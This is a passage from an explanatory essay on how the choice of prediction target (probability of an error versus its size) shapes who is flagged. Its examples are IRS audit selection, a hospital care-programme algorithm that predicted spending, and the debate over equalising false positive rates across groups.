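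Some loss functions have a similar effect without changing the data. *SHORE* (2025), a model of players' spending in digital games, uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. If errors above $1,000 count as large, the best score for business returns falls from $3,000 to $111, while rental returns score $667. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) shows that mean-type and median-type targets are the two extremes of this approach. Developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning also rescale rewards, partly to stop a few large values from dominating.

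A cap can protect innocent people from noise. With a $5,000 cap, the estimates for the ten unlucky kinds of return would fall to about $500, below the estimate for rental returns. The estimate for business returns would also fall to $500, even though their larger estimate is correct. Ten audits of each kind aren't enough to tell whether a large estimate is correct or due to noise.

Weights work in the other direction, by making large cases count for more in training. Gneiting proves that if each case has a weight *w*(*Y*), the target under squared error changes from the mean of *Y* to

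$$\frac{E[Y\,w(Y)]}{E[w(Y)]}.$$

If the weight is the amount itself, this becomes *E*[*Y*²]/*E*[*Y*]. Innocent cases have a weight of zero, so they drop out of training. The scores in the example become $100, $2,500 and $30,000, each of which is the size of the error when there is one. The team wanted the stakes to matter more, but this weighting removes the probability of an error from the scores.

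More also tried milder weights, combining them with a log target so that the two biases would cancel. For one linear model, weighting by the logarithm of sales halved the six-week shortfall, while weighting by sales produced an excess more than twice as large as the original shortfall. More found the best weight by trial and error.

Weights can also be used with a yes-or-no label. Suppose that each real error has a weight equal to its amount and each innocent return has a fixed weight *c*. The model then learns

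$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)c}$$

instead of *p*. With *c* = $1,000, the scores are 13% for wage returns, 63% for rental returns and 77% for business returns, the same order as for the raw amount. (When *p* is small for everyone, this order is always close to that of *r*.) The labels are still yes or no and the scores still run from 0 to 1, so a reviewer could easily mistake 77% for the chance of an error. The actual chance is 10%.

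### Predicting probability and size separately

A *two-part model*, or hurdle model, estimates *p* and *m* separately and multiplies them. *Skewed Pivot-Blend Modeling with Applications to Semicontinuous Outcomes* (2024) traces the idea to Cragg in 1971 and Mullahy in 1998. The part for *p* is often a logistic regression, and the part for *m* is fitted only to cases with an amount above zero. An office can then see both numbers for each person and distinguish a 10% chance of a $30,000 error from a certain error of $3,000.

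Some teams use the first model as a filter instead of multiplying the two models' predictions. Wang, Liu and Miao describe earlier systems in which the second model predicts spending only for customers the first predicts will buy. If the tax office did this with a 50% threshold, only wage returns would reach the second stage, so the system would never flag a business return, even though it includes a model of amounts.

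Wang and colleagues, who studied the charity mailings, have a different objection. The first model is trained only on whether people gave, so it may miss the characteristics of the few large donors, and multiplying by an amount later can't recover that information.

Wang, Liu and Miao answer part of this by training one neural network on both tasks at once. It estimates *p* together with the centre *μ* and spread *σ* of the logarithm of the amount, and the expected amount is

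$$r = p\,e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

On the same charity data, they trained the network 50 times with this loss and 50 times with squared error. The average gap between predicted and actual gifts, measured across ten bands of donors, was 17.6% with this loss and 21.0% with squared error. The best of the 50 runs with this loss would have earned the charity $15,498, compared with $14,712 for the winner of the original 1998 competition, but the best run overstates how well the method typically performs.

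The formula is also sensitive to *σ*. If the true spread is 1.5 and the model estimates 2, the expected amount is 2.4 times the correct value. Amounts also may not follow the assumed distribution. When Yu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, its estimate of the mean was almost exactly right for some skewed distributions and about 21% too low for another.

### Groups that are easier to predict

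How well a model can tell people apart also affects who is flagged, which is why group C received all 200 checks in the earlier example although errors were more common in group D. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives the example of a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The model's probabilities are all correct, but it has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants and little on the 2,000 minority applicants. It gives 1,000 of the majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance, while every minority applicant gets 10%. If staff read the applications in order of score, they fill every place before they reach any minority applicants, although about 200 of those applicants are qualified.

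More data would only sometimes help. Rastogi and Joachims point out that some schools don't offer advanced courses, so their pupils have no advanced grades for a model to use. Patients without insurance may lack the test results that would show whether they are eligible for a medical trial.

Rastogi and Joachims propose selecting the same share of the qualified people in each group. A high score helps an applicant but hurts someone on an audit list, so their remedy can do harm there. Suppose the 12,000 people are taxpayers rather than applicants, their scores are the chances of an error, and the office can make 500 checks. Ranking by probability produces about 50 false positives, all in the majority group. Catching the same share of errors in both groups would take about 323 checks in the minority group and 177 in the majority group, and would produce about 308 false positives, 290 of them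 in the minority group.

Predictability still affects scores when the target is an amount, because the highest scores go to groups in which large errors can be partly predicted from the return.

### Three targets for one hospital programme

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters when a programme has a fixed number of places. They used a public, partly synthetic version of the hospital data behind the healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' spending. The hospital automatically identified patients for a programme of extra care if their scores were in the top 3%. The researchers trained a linear model for each of three targets: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses.

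The three models did about equally well on most outcomes. The share of all costs or illnesses found among the selected patients varied by less than five percentage points, but the proportion of those patients who were Black varied by more than ten. The team then searched for the mix of the three predictions that would select the most Black patients, and found it was 5% total costs and 95% chronic illnesses. This mix still did reasonably well on every outcome.

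They also asked which patients' selection depended on the weights. After putting the predictions on a common scale, they calculated the best and worst rank each patient could have under any set of weights. Nearly 5% of patients were selected under some weights and not others. For comparison, they kept one target and looked at all the models that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Only about 1% to 2% of selections could change with the choice of model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the paper defines the first as a share of all patients and the second as a share of those selected.

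The choice mattered less when there were more places. With places for 10% of patients, more than half of the patients selected were the same under every mix. All three targets are amounts or counts, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the hospital predicted a yes-or-no outcome instead.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) counts how many different selections are equally good for a single yes-or-no target. If five of ten people are qualified and there are four places, 50 different lists contain exactly three qualified people. All 50 have the same number of correct selections, so someone has to choose among them on other grounds. If the qualified people differ in how much they stand to gain, adding up those gains would distinguish many of the lists.

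## Tax audits by likelihood of error or by dollars owed

The hospital study compared only amounts, so it can't show what happens when an office moves from a yes-or-no target to an amount. Testing that requires training both kinds of model on the same cases and knowing the right answer for every case, including those neither model would have picked. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has data of this kind. Between 2010 and 2014 it audited the returns of about 14,000 randomly chosen taxpayers a year, almost line by line. Two overlapping research teams have used these audits to compare targets, one looking at taxpayers' income and the other at their race.

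### Who the IRS audits

The IRS audited about 1% of individual returns in 2010 and 0.5% in 2016, according to figures cited by Black and colleagues. The rate fell most for people earning between $1 million and $5 million, from about 8% to 2.2%. In 2014, people with the lowest incomes had a higher audit rate than every other group except those earning nearly $1 million.

Errors follow a different pattern, since both their frequency and their average size broadly rise with income.

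Much of the gap comes from the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS audited 1.45% of the people who claimed the credit for 2014 and 0.31% of everyone else. The IRS carried out 94% of the EITC audits by post, and about two-thirds of them before paying the refund.

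The IRS keeps its audit selection methods confidential, but Black and colleagues say that since the 1970s it has used models that predict whether a return contains an error, which is a probability target.

### One audit budget, two targets

Black and colleagues pooled about 71,900 random audits from 2010–14, using three-quarters of the returns to train their models and the rest to test them. They trained one random forest to predict whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and another to predict the amount in dollars. (They limited the amounts to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, a cap of the sort described earlier.) They ranked the test returns by each model's score and selected from the top until the list represented 0.644% of all taxpayers, or 1,125,000 audits a year, which was the average audit rate in those years. Since the IRS had already audited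 every test return, they could look up what auditing each list would have found.

They did the same with gradient boosting, which also combines many decision trees, and with linear discriminant analysis, a simpler method similar to the one the IRS has traditionally used. In the table, the number of audits without a substantial error is the no-change rate multiplied by 1,125,000.

| Model | Target | Tax found | No-change rate | Audits without a substantial error | Examiners' time |
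|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | Probability | $6.07bn | 12.8% | 144,000 | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Probability | $3.05bn | 3.5% | 39,000 | $0.08bn |
| Gradient boosting | Probability | $4.05bn | 4.2% | 47,000 | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.22bn | 23.3% | 262,000 | $0.50bn |
| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.20bn | 20.0% | 225,000 | $0.50bn |
| Perfect knowledge of amounts | – | $29.40bn | 0% | 0 | $0.33bn |

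Switching the random forest from predicting the likelihood that someone understated their tax to predicting the amount brings in another $7.17 billion. It also puts about 223,000 more people through an audit that finds nothing substantial, or one for every $32,000 of extra tax. The no-change rate is the share of flags that are false positives, meaning the person understated their tax by less than $200 or overpaid.

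The 3.5% rate makes the probability target look good because it comes from a much better classifier than the IRS has traditionally used. Compared with the linear model, the amount-trained forest finds $4.15 billion more and leads to 118,000 more audits of returns with no substantial error.

Of the two amount models, the random forest yields only $20 million more than gradient boosting, and it produces about 37,000 more false positives. The extra revenue is about $540 per additional false positive, so an office that looked only at revenue would choose the random forest and gain very little for the additional intrusion.

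These figures are less precise than they look. The test set held about 18,000 returns, and 0.644% of that is 116. Each list may hold more or fewer, because some returns in the sample represent more taxpayers than others, but national totals based on so few returns could easily shift a lot. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between 3.5% and 23.3%, but it may explain the difference between the two amount models.

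The choice of target also changes who gets audited. The probability-trained forest mostly picked people in the lower middle and middle of the income range and almost nobody in the top fifth, which began at about $86,000. The amount-trained models selected people at rates that rose almost steadily with income. An auditor who knew the amounts perfectly would have chosen about 23% of the people on the amount-trained forest's list, but practically none of those on the probability-trained forest's list.

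For each tenth of the income distribution, Black and colleagues give the probability-trained forest's false positive rate, which is the share of people with correct returns whom it selected for audit. The rate was 0.4%, or about 1 in 250, for people reporting roughly $26,000 to $36,000, and it rounded to zero in the other nine groups. The forest caught 5.6% of the people in that income range who had understated their tax, and nobody in the top tenth.

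Black and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the models trained on the amount owed. Since most of the audits moved to high earners, most of the 262,000 false positives probably did too, but the audit rates alone can't confirm this. A group's audit rate includes people who did owe money, so it can rise without those who didn't becoming more likely to be audited.

### Higher cutoffs and fairness constraints

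Black and colleagues tried two ways of changing the results while keeping a probability target.

The first was to raise the cutoff for a substantial error. Audits chosen by a forest trained on errors above $1,000 found $4.92 billion and fell on much the same people as before. At $5,000, the audits found $6.48 billion but were concentrated even more on lower incomes. At $10,000, they moved almost entirely to high earners and found $10.1 billion, nearly as much as with the forest trained on amounts. This fits the earlier point that a probability target with a high enough cutoff behaves like a magnitude target, although the result at $5,000 shows that the change needn't be gradual.

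The no-change rate at the $10,000 cutoff was 64.1%. That seems alarming, but the study defines a substantial error by the cutoff, so the figure appears to count a $9,000 error as no change. If so, it isn't comparable with the 23.3% for the amount-trained forest. (The same table gives a net revenue for this model that is higher than its gross revenue, so at least one of its figures is wrong.)

The second approach was to add a fairness constraint during training, with the ten income groups as the groups to be treated alike. Black and colleagues tried three, each on a probability-trained forest:

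| Constraint across income groups | Tax found | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.05bn | 3.5% |
| Equal audit rates | $2.75bn | 8.0% |
| Equal chance of catching people who owe | $0.69bn | 12.4% |
| Equal chances for people who owe and for people who don't | $0.53bn | 13.6% |

All three constraints lost money and produced more false positives, and none achieved the equality it was meant to produce, because the training method equalizes the groups over all of a model's predictions, while the IRS acts only on the highest 0.644% of them. The second constraint, for example, appeared to work on the training data, where the model correctly classified between 98% and nearly 100% of the people who owed money in every income group. But the audit list drawn from the model's highest scores caught only 3.4% of the people who owed money in the lowest income group and 0.9% in the second highest.

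The constrained models used a smaller training sample because the method is slow. An unconstrained forest trained on a sample of the same size found $3.19 billion with a 4.5% no-change rate, so the smaller sample did not cause the constrained models' worse results.

Black and colleagues also required that the audit rate never fall as income rises. This cost only $50 million and raised the no-change rate to 4.0%. The resulting list met the rule with the least possible change, by auditing every income tenth from the fourth upwards at the same rate. It still found less than a third of what the amount-trained forest found. The rule limits how many people the IRS picks from each income group, but within a group the model still selects people by how likely they are to have made an error, not by the size of the error.

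### When the budget is in dollars

So far every audit has counted equally against the budget. Black and colleagues estimate from examiners' hours and pay that an average audit costs about $71 when the forest ranks by probability and $444 when it ranks by amount. The costs differ because examiners usually have to meet high earners in person, while a letter is often enough for someone with a low income.

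They then replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million, roughly what the IRS spent each year on this part of the work. If the IRS goes down each list until the money runs out, it finds $3.7 billion with the ranking by probability and $2.2 billion with the ranking by amount, which reverses the amount target's earlier advantage.

The no-change rates in this test were 4% for probability and 30% for amount. At the average costs above, $125 million would pay for about 1.8 million audits chosen by probability or 280,000 chosen by amount. That gives roughly 70,000 false positives for probability and 84,000 for amount. The amount target's flags are therefore wrong more than seven times as often, but it wrongly flags only about a fifth more people.

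Predicting the amount owed no longer moves audits up the income scale if the IRS takes audit costs into account when it ranks returns. When Black and colleagues ranked returns by predicted result per dollar of audit cost, the amount-trained and probability-trained forests both selected almost entirely people with low incomes. The amount-trained forest still found more money ($21.1 billion, compared with $19.0 billion), but its no-change rate was higher (35%, compared with 29%).

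Audits of low-income taxpayers are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to conduct them by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission, disallowing the claim. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal EITC audits in which up to 75% of the taxpayers were counted as noncompliant because the letter never reached them, they didn't reply or their reply was insufficient. Some of them may well have been entitled to the money.

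### Race and the Earned Income Tax Credit

Tax returns don't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used these estimates to measure the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers across about 148 million returns for 2014. Weighting each taxpayer by the estimated probability gives a gap of 0.81 percentage points, and fitting a straight line relating audits to that probability gives 1.34.

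The first estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with higher estimated probabilities. The team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which record race, and found both patterns. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Results for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

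Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the audit gap in the team's main breakdown. Most of the gap comes from different audit rates among claimants. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

The first version of the study, which Elzayn, Smith and colleagues released under the same title in January 2023, emphasised the difference between likelihood and amount. Its abstract lists three policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers, the first of which is designing the selection algorithm to minimise the no-change rate. *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, by Stanford's SIEPR, says that a model predicting whether someone had underreported at least $100 would select more Black taxpayers, while one predicting the amount would select more non-Black taxpayers.

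Bryant and Huang (2023), in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*, link the difference to income, because Black taxpayers earn less on average, so they have less income to leave off a return. They add that the model that predicted dollar amounts brought in more revenue.

### Which dollars to pursue

The 2024 version puts most weight on a different choice, whether the IRS looks for wrongly claimed credits alone or for all unpaid tax. These goals differ because an EITC claimant can underpay by claiming too much credit, reporting too little income, or both. Elzayn and colleagues used data from random audits of EITC claimants to train a random forest for each goal, then selected the top 1.45% for audit. They also ranked the claimants by the true amounts to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of prediction errors.

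| Basis for selecting EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Both forests predict dollars but differ in which dollars they count, so this table does not compare a probability target with a magnitude target.

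The two goals lead auditors to different kinds of error. Among the returns with the largest true credit overclaims, 80% claimed a child or other dependent who didn't qualify. Such mistakes are more common among Black claimants (about 27% of returns, compared with 16% for non-Black claimants). Elzayn and colleagues don't investigate why, but suggest that lower marriage rates and rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child may contribute. Among the returns with the largest total underreporting, 86% understated business income. Some of these people earn too much to qualify for the EITC but report so little that they appear eligible, and they are disproportionately non-Black.

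The IRS publicly describes its main EITC selection programme as a search for people who don't meet the rules for refundable credits. The forest that predicts credit overclaims also closely reproduces the actual audit rates, and real audits in 2014 were much more strongly associated with its scores than with the other forest's. This is good evidence about the IRS's goal, although the team could not publish the details of its models.

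The later version keeps the comparison of likelihood and amount in an appendix, where the result depends on whether the IRS pursues total underreporting or credit overclaims. For total underreporting, a yes-or-no model trained on whether the error exceeds $100 selects relatively more Black claimants than a model trained on the amount, as the 2023 version found. For credit overclaims, the yes-or-no model produces the smaller racial gap. Because the IRS concentrates on credits, Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the choice between likelihood and amount doesn't explain the gap they observed.

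The revision keeps the earlier result but limits what that result can explain. The 2023 finding describes what would happen if the IRS were looking for unpaid tax of every kind. If the agency is looking mainly for wrongly claimed credits, a switch from likelihood to dollars would leave the racial gap in place and might widen it. The abstract of the published version (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) mentions only the choice of what to pursue.

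A likely reason is that credits have a maximum. In 2014 the EITC was worth at most $496 to someone without children and $6,143 to someone with three or more. The returns with the largest credit overclaims averaged $8,191 in overclaims, counting two other credits as well, while those with the largest total underreporting averaged $22,578 in underreporting. A cap brings the ranking by amount closer to the ranking by probability, as with the capped amounts described earlier. Mistakes about children also tend to produce the larger credit overclaims, which could explain why predicting the amount slightly widens the gap. Elzayn and colleagues use the cap to explain why looking for total underreporting leads to business income, but applying it to the choice between likelihood and amount is an inference they don't test.

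### Audit rates are not false positive rates

Elzayn and colleagues report that 89.1% of the returns selected for audit contained some underreporting when the forest predicted credit overclaims, and 90.2% when it predicted total underreporting. With about 410,000 audits among 28.3 million claimants, roughly 45,000 fully compliant people would be audited under the first goal and 40,000 under the second. Changing the goal reverses the racial gap in audits but hardly changes the number of false positives. The study doesn't break down these compliant people by race.

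For the real audits, the paper sorts claimants into eleven groups by how much tax they had underreported. One group had underreported less than a dollar, so its audit rate is a false positive rate in the strict sense. That rate was higher for Black claimants, as were the audit rates in the other ten groups.

An appendix table lists "false positive rates" of 2.2% for Black claimants and 0.9% for others for the random forest that predicts credit overclaims. But the table counts anyone the model selected as a false positive unless they were among the 1.45% with the largest true overclaims. Someone who had wrongly claimed $2,000 could count as a false positive, so the rates don't measure the risk to innocent people.

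A more useful table compares the results of random audits with an IRS indicator that marks returns on which a claimed child is likely to be ineligible. The indicator wrongly marked about 5% of Black claimants whose children did qualify, compared with 3% of other such claimants. But the table also implies that about 36% of the marks on Black claimants were wrong, compared with about half of those on other claimants. The two measures give opposite results, as they did in the first invented example.

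The records the IRS uses to check who a child's parents are may explain part of the gap. Among children claimed by Black taxpayers, 54% have no father's details on the birth record that the IRS receives, compared with 37% of those claimed by others. Without those details, the IRS has more difficulty confirming a father who does qualify. Removing six features strongly associated with race from the team's own credit model substantially reduced the gap, and the model still found about as much money. The IRS may therefore be able to reduce the gap without changing its goal, though the team can't say whether the same features matter in the confidential models.

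### Objections to pursuing the larger amounts

The most practical objection to targeting total underreporting instead of credit overclaims is the cost of the audits. Elzayn and colleagues put the average audit of an EITC return with substantial business income at $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The change would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and increase examination costs almost tenfold.

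The extra tax would still far exceed the extra cost. Average underreporting on a selected return rises from $5,952 to $10,164, while the cost of an audit rises by at most $347. When the team subtracted the cost of each audit before ranking, the racial pattern hardly changed.

This seems to contradict Black and colleagues, who found that taking costs into account sent nearly all audits to people with low incomes, because the two studies set different limits. Black and colleagues limited the money spent, while Elzayn and colleagues limited the number of audits, and the two limits call for different rankings, as the earlier example with a $4,000 budget showed. An amount of $5,952 from a $23 audit is about $258 for each dollar spent, while $10,164 from a $370 audit is about $27. Elzayn and colleagues accept that in the short term the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants. The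 IRS could eventually lower the cost by checking more business deductions by mail, which it has said it will study.

A second objection is that predicting amounts leads to more audits of people who did nothing wrong. It produced 223,000 additional false positives in the income study, and the $32,000 of extra tax for each of them doesn't necessarily justify this. The tax is a transfer to the government from people who owed it, whereas an innocent person's time and peace of mind are lost. Black and colleagues had no data on how much audits burden taxpayers. They point out that audits of high earners can be more involved, but that an audit of a poor person often freezes a refund the family was relying on. More false positives could therefore do more or less total harm, depending on how these burdens compare.

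The choice of target could also affect deterrence. If people learned that the IRS pursued only large sums, they might take more chances with small ones. Black and colleagues leave this question to later work, and neither study models how taxpayers would respond to a new policy. The probability-trained forest has a similar problem, because it would give the top fifth of earners little reason to fear an audit. Audits can also deter people from claiming what the law allows. Bryant and Huang cite research showing that people who have had an EITC audit are less likely to claim the credit in later years, even when they probably qualify.

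The labels may also be inaccurate. Black and colleagues note that random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes. A model trained on these audits to predict amounts will therefore tend to underestimate what high earners owe. Better data might shift audits further towards them.

Ordinary audits have the opposite problem among the lowest-income taxpayers, because an eligible parent who never answers the audit letter is recorded as correctly flagged. Bryant and Huang warn that a model trained on such records could learn to pick out the people least able to get through an audit, and their unanswered letters would then be treated as further evidence that the model was right. Both research teams mostly avoided this loop by training on people the IRS had chosen at random.

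## Whose loss is counted as the stake

Whether predicting amounts is fairer depends on what the amount measures. In the tax simulations, predicting the amount of unpaid tax moved audits from people on modest incomes to high earners, because unpaid tax tends to rise with income. Other amounts depend on what people have already been able to get, and predicting those can work against people who have had less.

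### Predicted spending and unmet need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, and many hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the spending-based algorithm mentioned earlier. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

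Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% of patients and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers had the scores, the later costs and the medical records, so they could compare each patient's score with both their costs and how ill they were.

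The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. But at the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

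The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover doesn't explain this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble arranging transport, time off work and childcare, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases may also play a part. Untreated illness adds nothing to medical bills, so a model that predicts spending gives it little weight.

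Comparing average costs would not have revealed the problem. Black patients cost 12% more than White patients overall but had 58% more active chronic illnesses. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed the usual validity checks as a reliable, well-measured target.

Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how many people the programme had passed over by simulating a change in who was selected. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Being flagged in this system brings help, so false negatives are the errors that hurt people.

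They also trained a new model for each of the three targets that Watson-Daniels and colleagues later compared. The table shows the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

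The original software and all three of these models had magnitude targets, so the improvement came from changing the unit from dollars to illnesses. Counting illnesses also has faults. It gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure and probably misses illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those predicted to have the most illnesses would have given 26.9%.

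The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target from cost to an index combining cost and health, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that can pick the least biased of the three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients, so a team could compare targets before building a full system.

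### What a dollar is worth to the person who loses it

Dollars can also mislead when the records are complete, because the same sum matters more to someone who has little. Economists often represent this by taking a person's well-being to be the logarithm of their money. Someone who has *W* dollars and loses *L* of them then suffers a loss of

$$\ln W - \ln (W-L) = \ln\frac{W}{W-L}.$$

Suppose thieves take $300 from someone who has $1,500 and $5,000 from someone who has $500,000. If well-being is measured by the logarithm of wealth, the first person loses ln(1,500/1,200), or about 0.223, and the second loses ln(500,000/495,000), or about 0.010. The second loss is nearly 17 times as large in dollars, but the first is about 22 times as large in well-being. A fraud team that ranked suspected thefts by expected loss of well-being would put a 5% chance of the $300 theft ahead of the $5,000 theft,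 even if the team were certain of the latter. The team would still be using a magnitude target, but measuring it in well-being instead of dollars.

The figure of 22 depends heavily on the logarithm. If well-being rises with the square root of money, the first loss is only about 1.15 times as large as the second. If it follows −1/*W*, another common choice, the first is about 8,250 times as large. The team can't determine which curve is right from records of past thefts, so someone has to choose one.

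Unpaid tax is a loss to the public budget, and recovering $5,000 helps the budget more than recovering $300, no matter who pays. Dollars are therefore a reasonable unit for what an audit recovers, but the burden of a mistaken audit falls on the person audited.

Black and colleagues note that people on low incomes may be waiting for a tax refund to pay for rent, car repairs or healthcare. A family might live on $4,000 a quarter and need $2,000 for a car repair, which its refund would cover. The tax authority freezes the refund, finds nothing wrong and pays it a quarter late. If the family can't borrow, it has $2,000 left to live on in the first quarter and $6,000 in the second, instead of $4,000 in each. It loses no money, but on the logarithmic scale it loses ln(4/3), or about 0.29. A high earner who lives on $60,000 a quarter and pays an accountant $3,000 to deal with an audit loses about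 0.05, so the family's audit does more than five times as much harm.

On a logarithmic scale, the same dollar loss counts for less at a higher income, which could justify some of the extra false positives that come with predicting amounts. In the tax simulations, the random forest trained on amounts wrongly flagged about 6.7 times as many people as the one trained on probability. The people wrongly flagged by the probability model had incomes of around $31,000. If every wrong audit cost the same in dollars, the amount model would do less total harm on this scale only if the people it wrongly flagged typically earned more than about $208,000. The top tenth of taxpayers started at about $127,000, so this is possible but far from certain. Audits of high earners can also be more involved, which would raise the required income further.

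There are also moral reasons to give more weight to losses among the poor. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, describe *prioritarianism*, the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are. One objection is that many small losses to rich people can still outweigh a serious loss to a poor one. On the logarithmic scale, 23 people who each lose $5,000 out of $500,000 outweigh the person who loses $300 out of $1,500.

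Kuppler and colleagues also describe *sufficiency*, the view that everyone should have enough to meet their basic needs. Whether a loss leaves a household below that level is a yes-or-no question, so someone who holds this view might prefer a probability target. Predicting the chance that a theft leaves a family without enough for food could protect poor people better than predicting the dollars stolen. But the level is somewhat arbitrary, as they point out, and the smallest gain below it counts for more than the largest gain above it.

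### Should false positive rates be equal?

Many people think that innocent people should face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever group they belong to. ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS relied on this idea. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had marked 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

In the invented tax office with 200 checks, both targets break this rule because each puts the whole risk on one group. Equal rates would require 100 checks in each group under either target, and the office would recover $115,000 on average and produce 160 false positives. Under the rule, changing the target therefore can't move the burden from one group to the other, though it can still affect who is picked within each group.

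Equal rates can still cause unequal harm. If a wrong check does 5.6 times as much harm to someone in group A as to someone in group B, as with the frozen refund and the accountant's bill, the office would have to make about 30 checks in A and 170 in B for innocent people in both groups to face the same expected harm.

The philosopher Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Suppose a teacher marks papers from two classes. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 and 20. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each class are correct, so two are wrong in the first and four in the second. The false positive rate, which is the share of A papers given a B, is 2/20 (10%) in the first class and 4/10 (40%) in the second.

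A student in the second class who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long says the student has no reason to wish they had been in the other class, because the teacher would have marked the same paper the same way. Long argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, the difference in rates gives nobody a complaint of unfairness.

This argument is weaker when an innocent person's group affects the evidence about them. For example, the gaps in birth records described earlier may make it harder for the IRS to clear an eligible Black father, so he does have a reason to wish he belonged to the group with better records. Long accepts that people can object to a needlessly inaccurate system, and treats unequal rates as a reason to look for such inaccuracy.

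Long also says that if a score is equally reliable for two groups and everyone faces the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. This often happens, but not always, as the earlier example of groups C and D shows.

Equalising false positive rates can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Long imagines a government using COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. The hospital programme is similar, because a false positive there is a relatively healthy patient who gets extra care.

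Corbett-Davies and Goel show how the rule can make everyone worse off when a flag is harmful. They suppose that detaining a defendant in Broward County is worthwhile at a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants would equalise false positive rates with the least loss of overall benefit. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures by mistake.) Judges would then detain some white defendants whose risk doesn't justify it. They would also release some black defendants above the 25% threshold, and the resulting crimes would fall mostly on those defendants' own communities.

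A developer could also equalise the rates by discarding information about black defendants. In the Broward data, the rates become equal only when the predictions for those defendants are barely better than chance. In a 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three colleagues conclude that popular definitions of fairness typically lead to policies that are worse than some alternative on every goal at stake.

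Both papers prefer to set thresholds according to the harms and benefits of each decision. That supports a magnitude target when stakes differ, provided the harm of a wrong flag is part of the calculation. Long adds that if errors do more harm to one group, that group may need a different threshold. But someone has to put a value on the harm, and an office that sets that value too low can justify almost any number of false positives. Adding up separate decisions can also miss harm to a whole community. Long acknowledges that each further wrong detention may do more damage in a community that already has many.

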